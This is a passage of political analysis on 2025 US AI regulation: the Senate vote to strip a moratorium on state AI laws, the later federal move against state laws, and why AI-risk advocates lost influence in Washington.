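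Congress was less hostile to AI regulation than the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many senators wanted to protect children, musicians or their states' rights, so the vote is little evidence that they worried about extinction. It does show that opposition to AI regulation was not general in Washington. After the ban failed, the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, which suggests that states were still receptive to calls for regulation.

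Little of the advocates' loss of influence in Washington can be traced to failed warnings. They lost it in January 2025, when Republicans took over from Democrats, and three states governed by Democrats passed AI laws afterwards. If failed warnings had been the main cause, the loss should have come after the summer of 2025, and among Democrats as well as Republicans. The failures did give opponents a good talking point, which Sacks and Sriram Krishnan both used. It may have convinced some officials with no settled view, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote.
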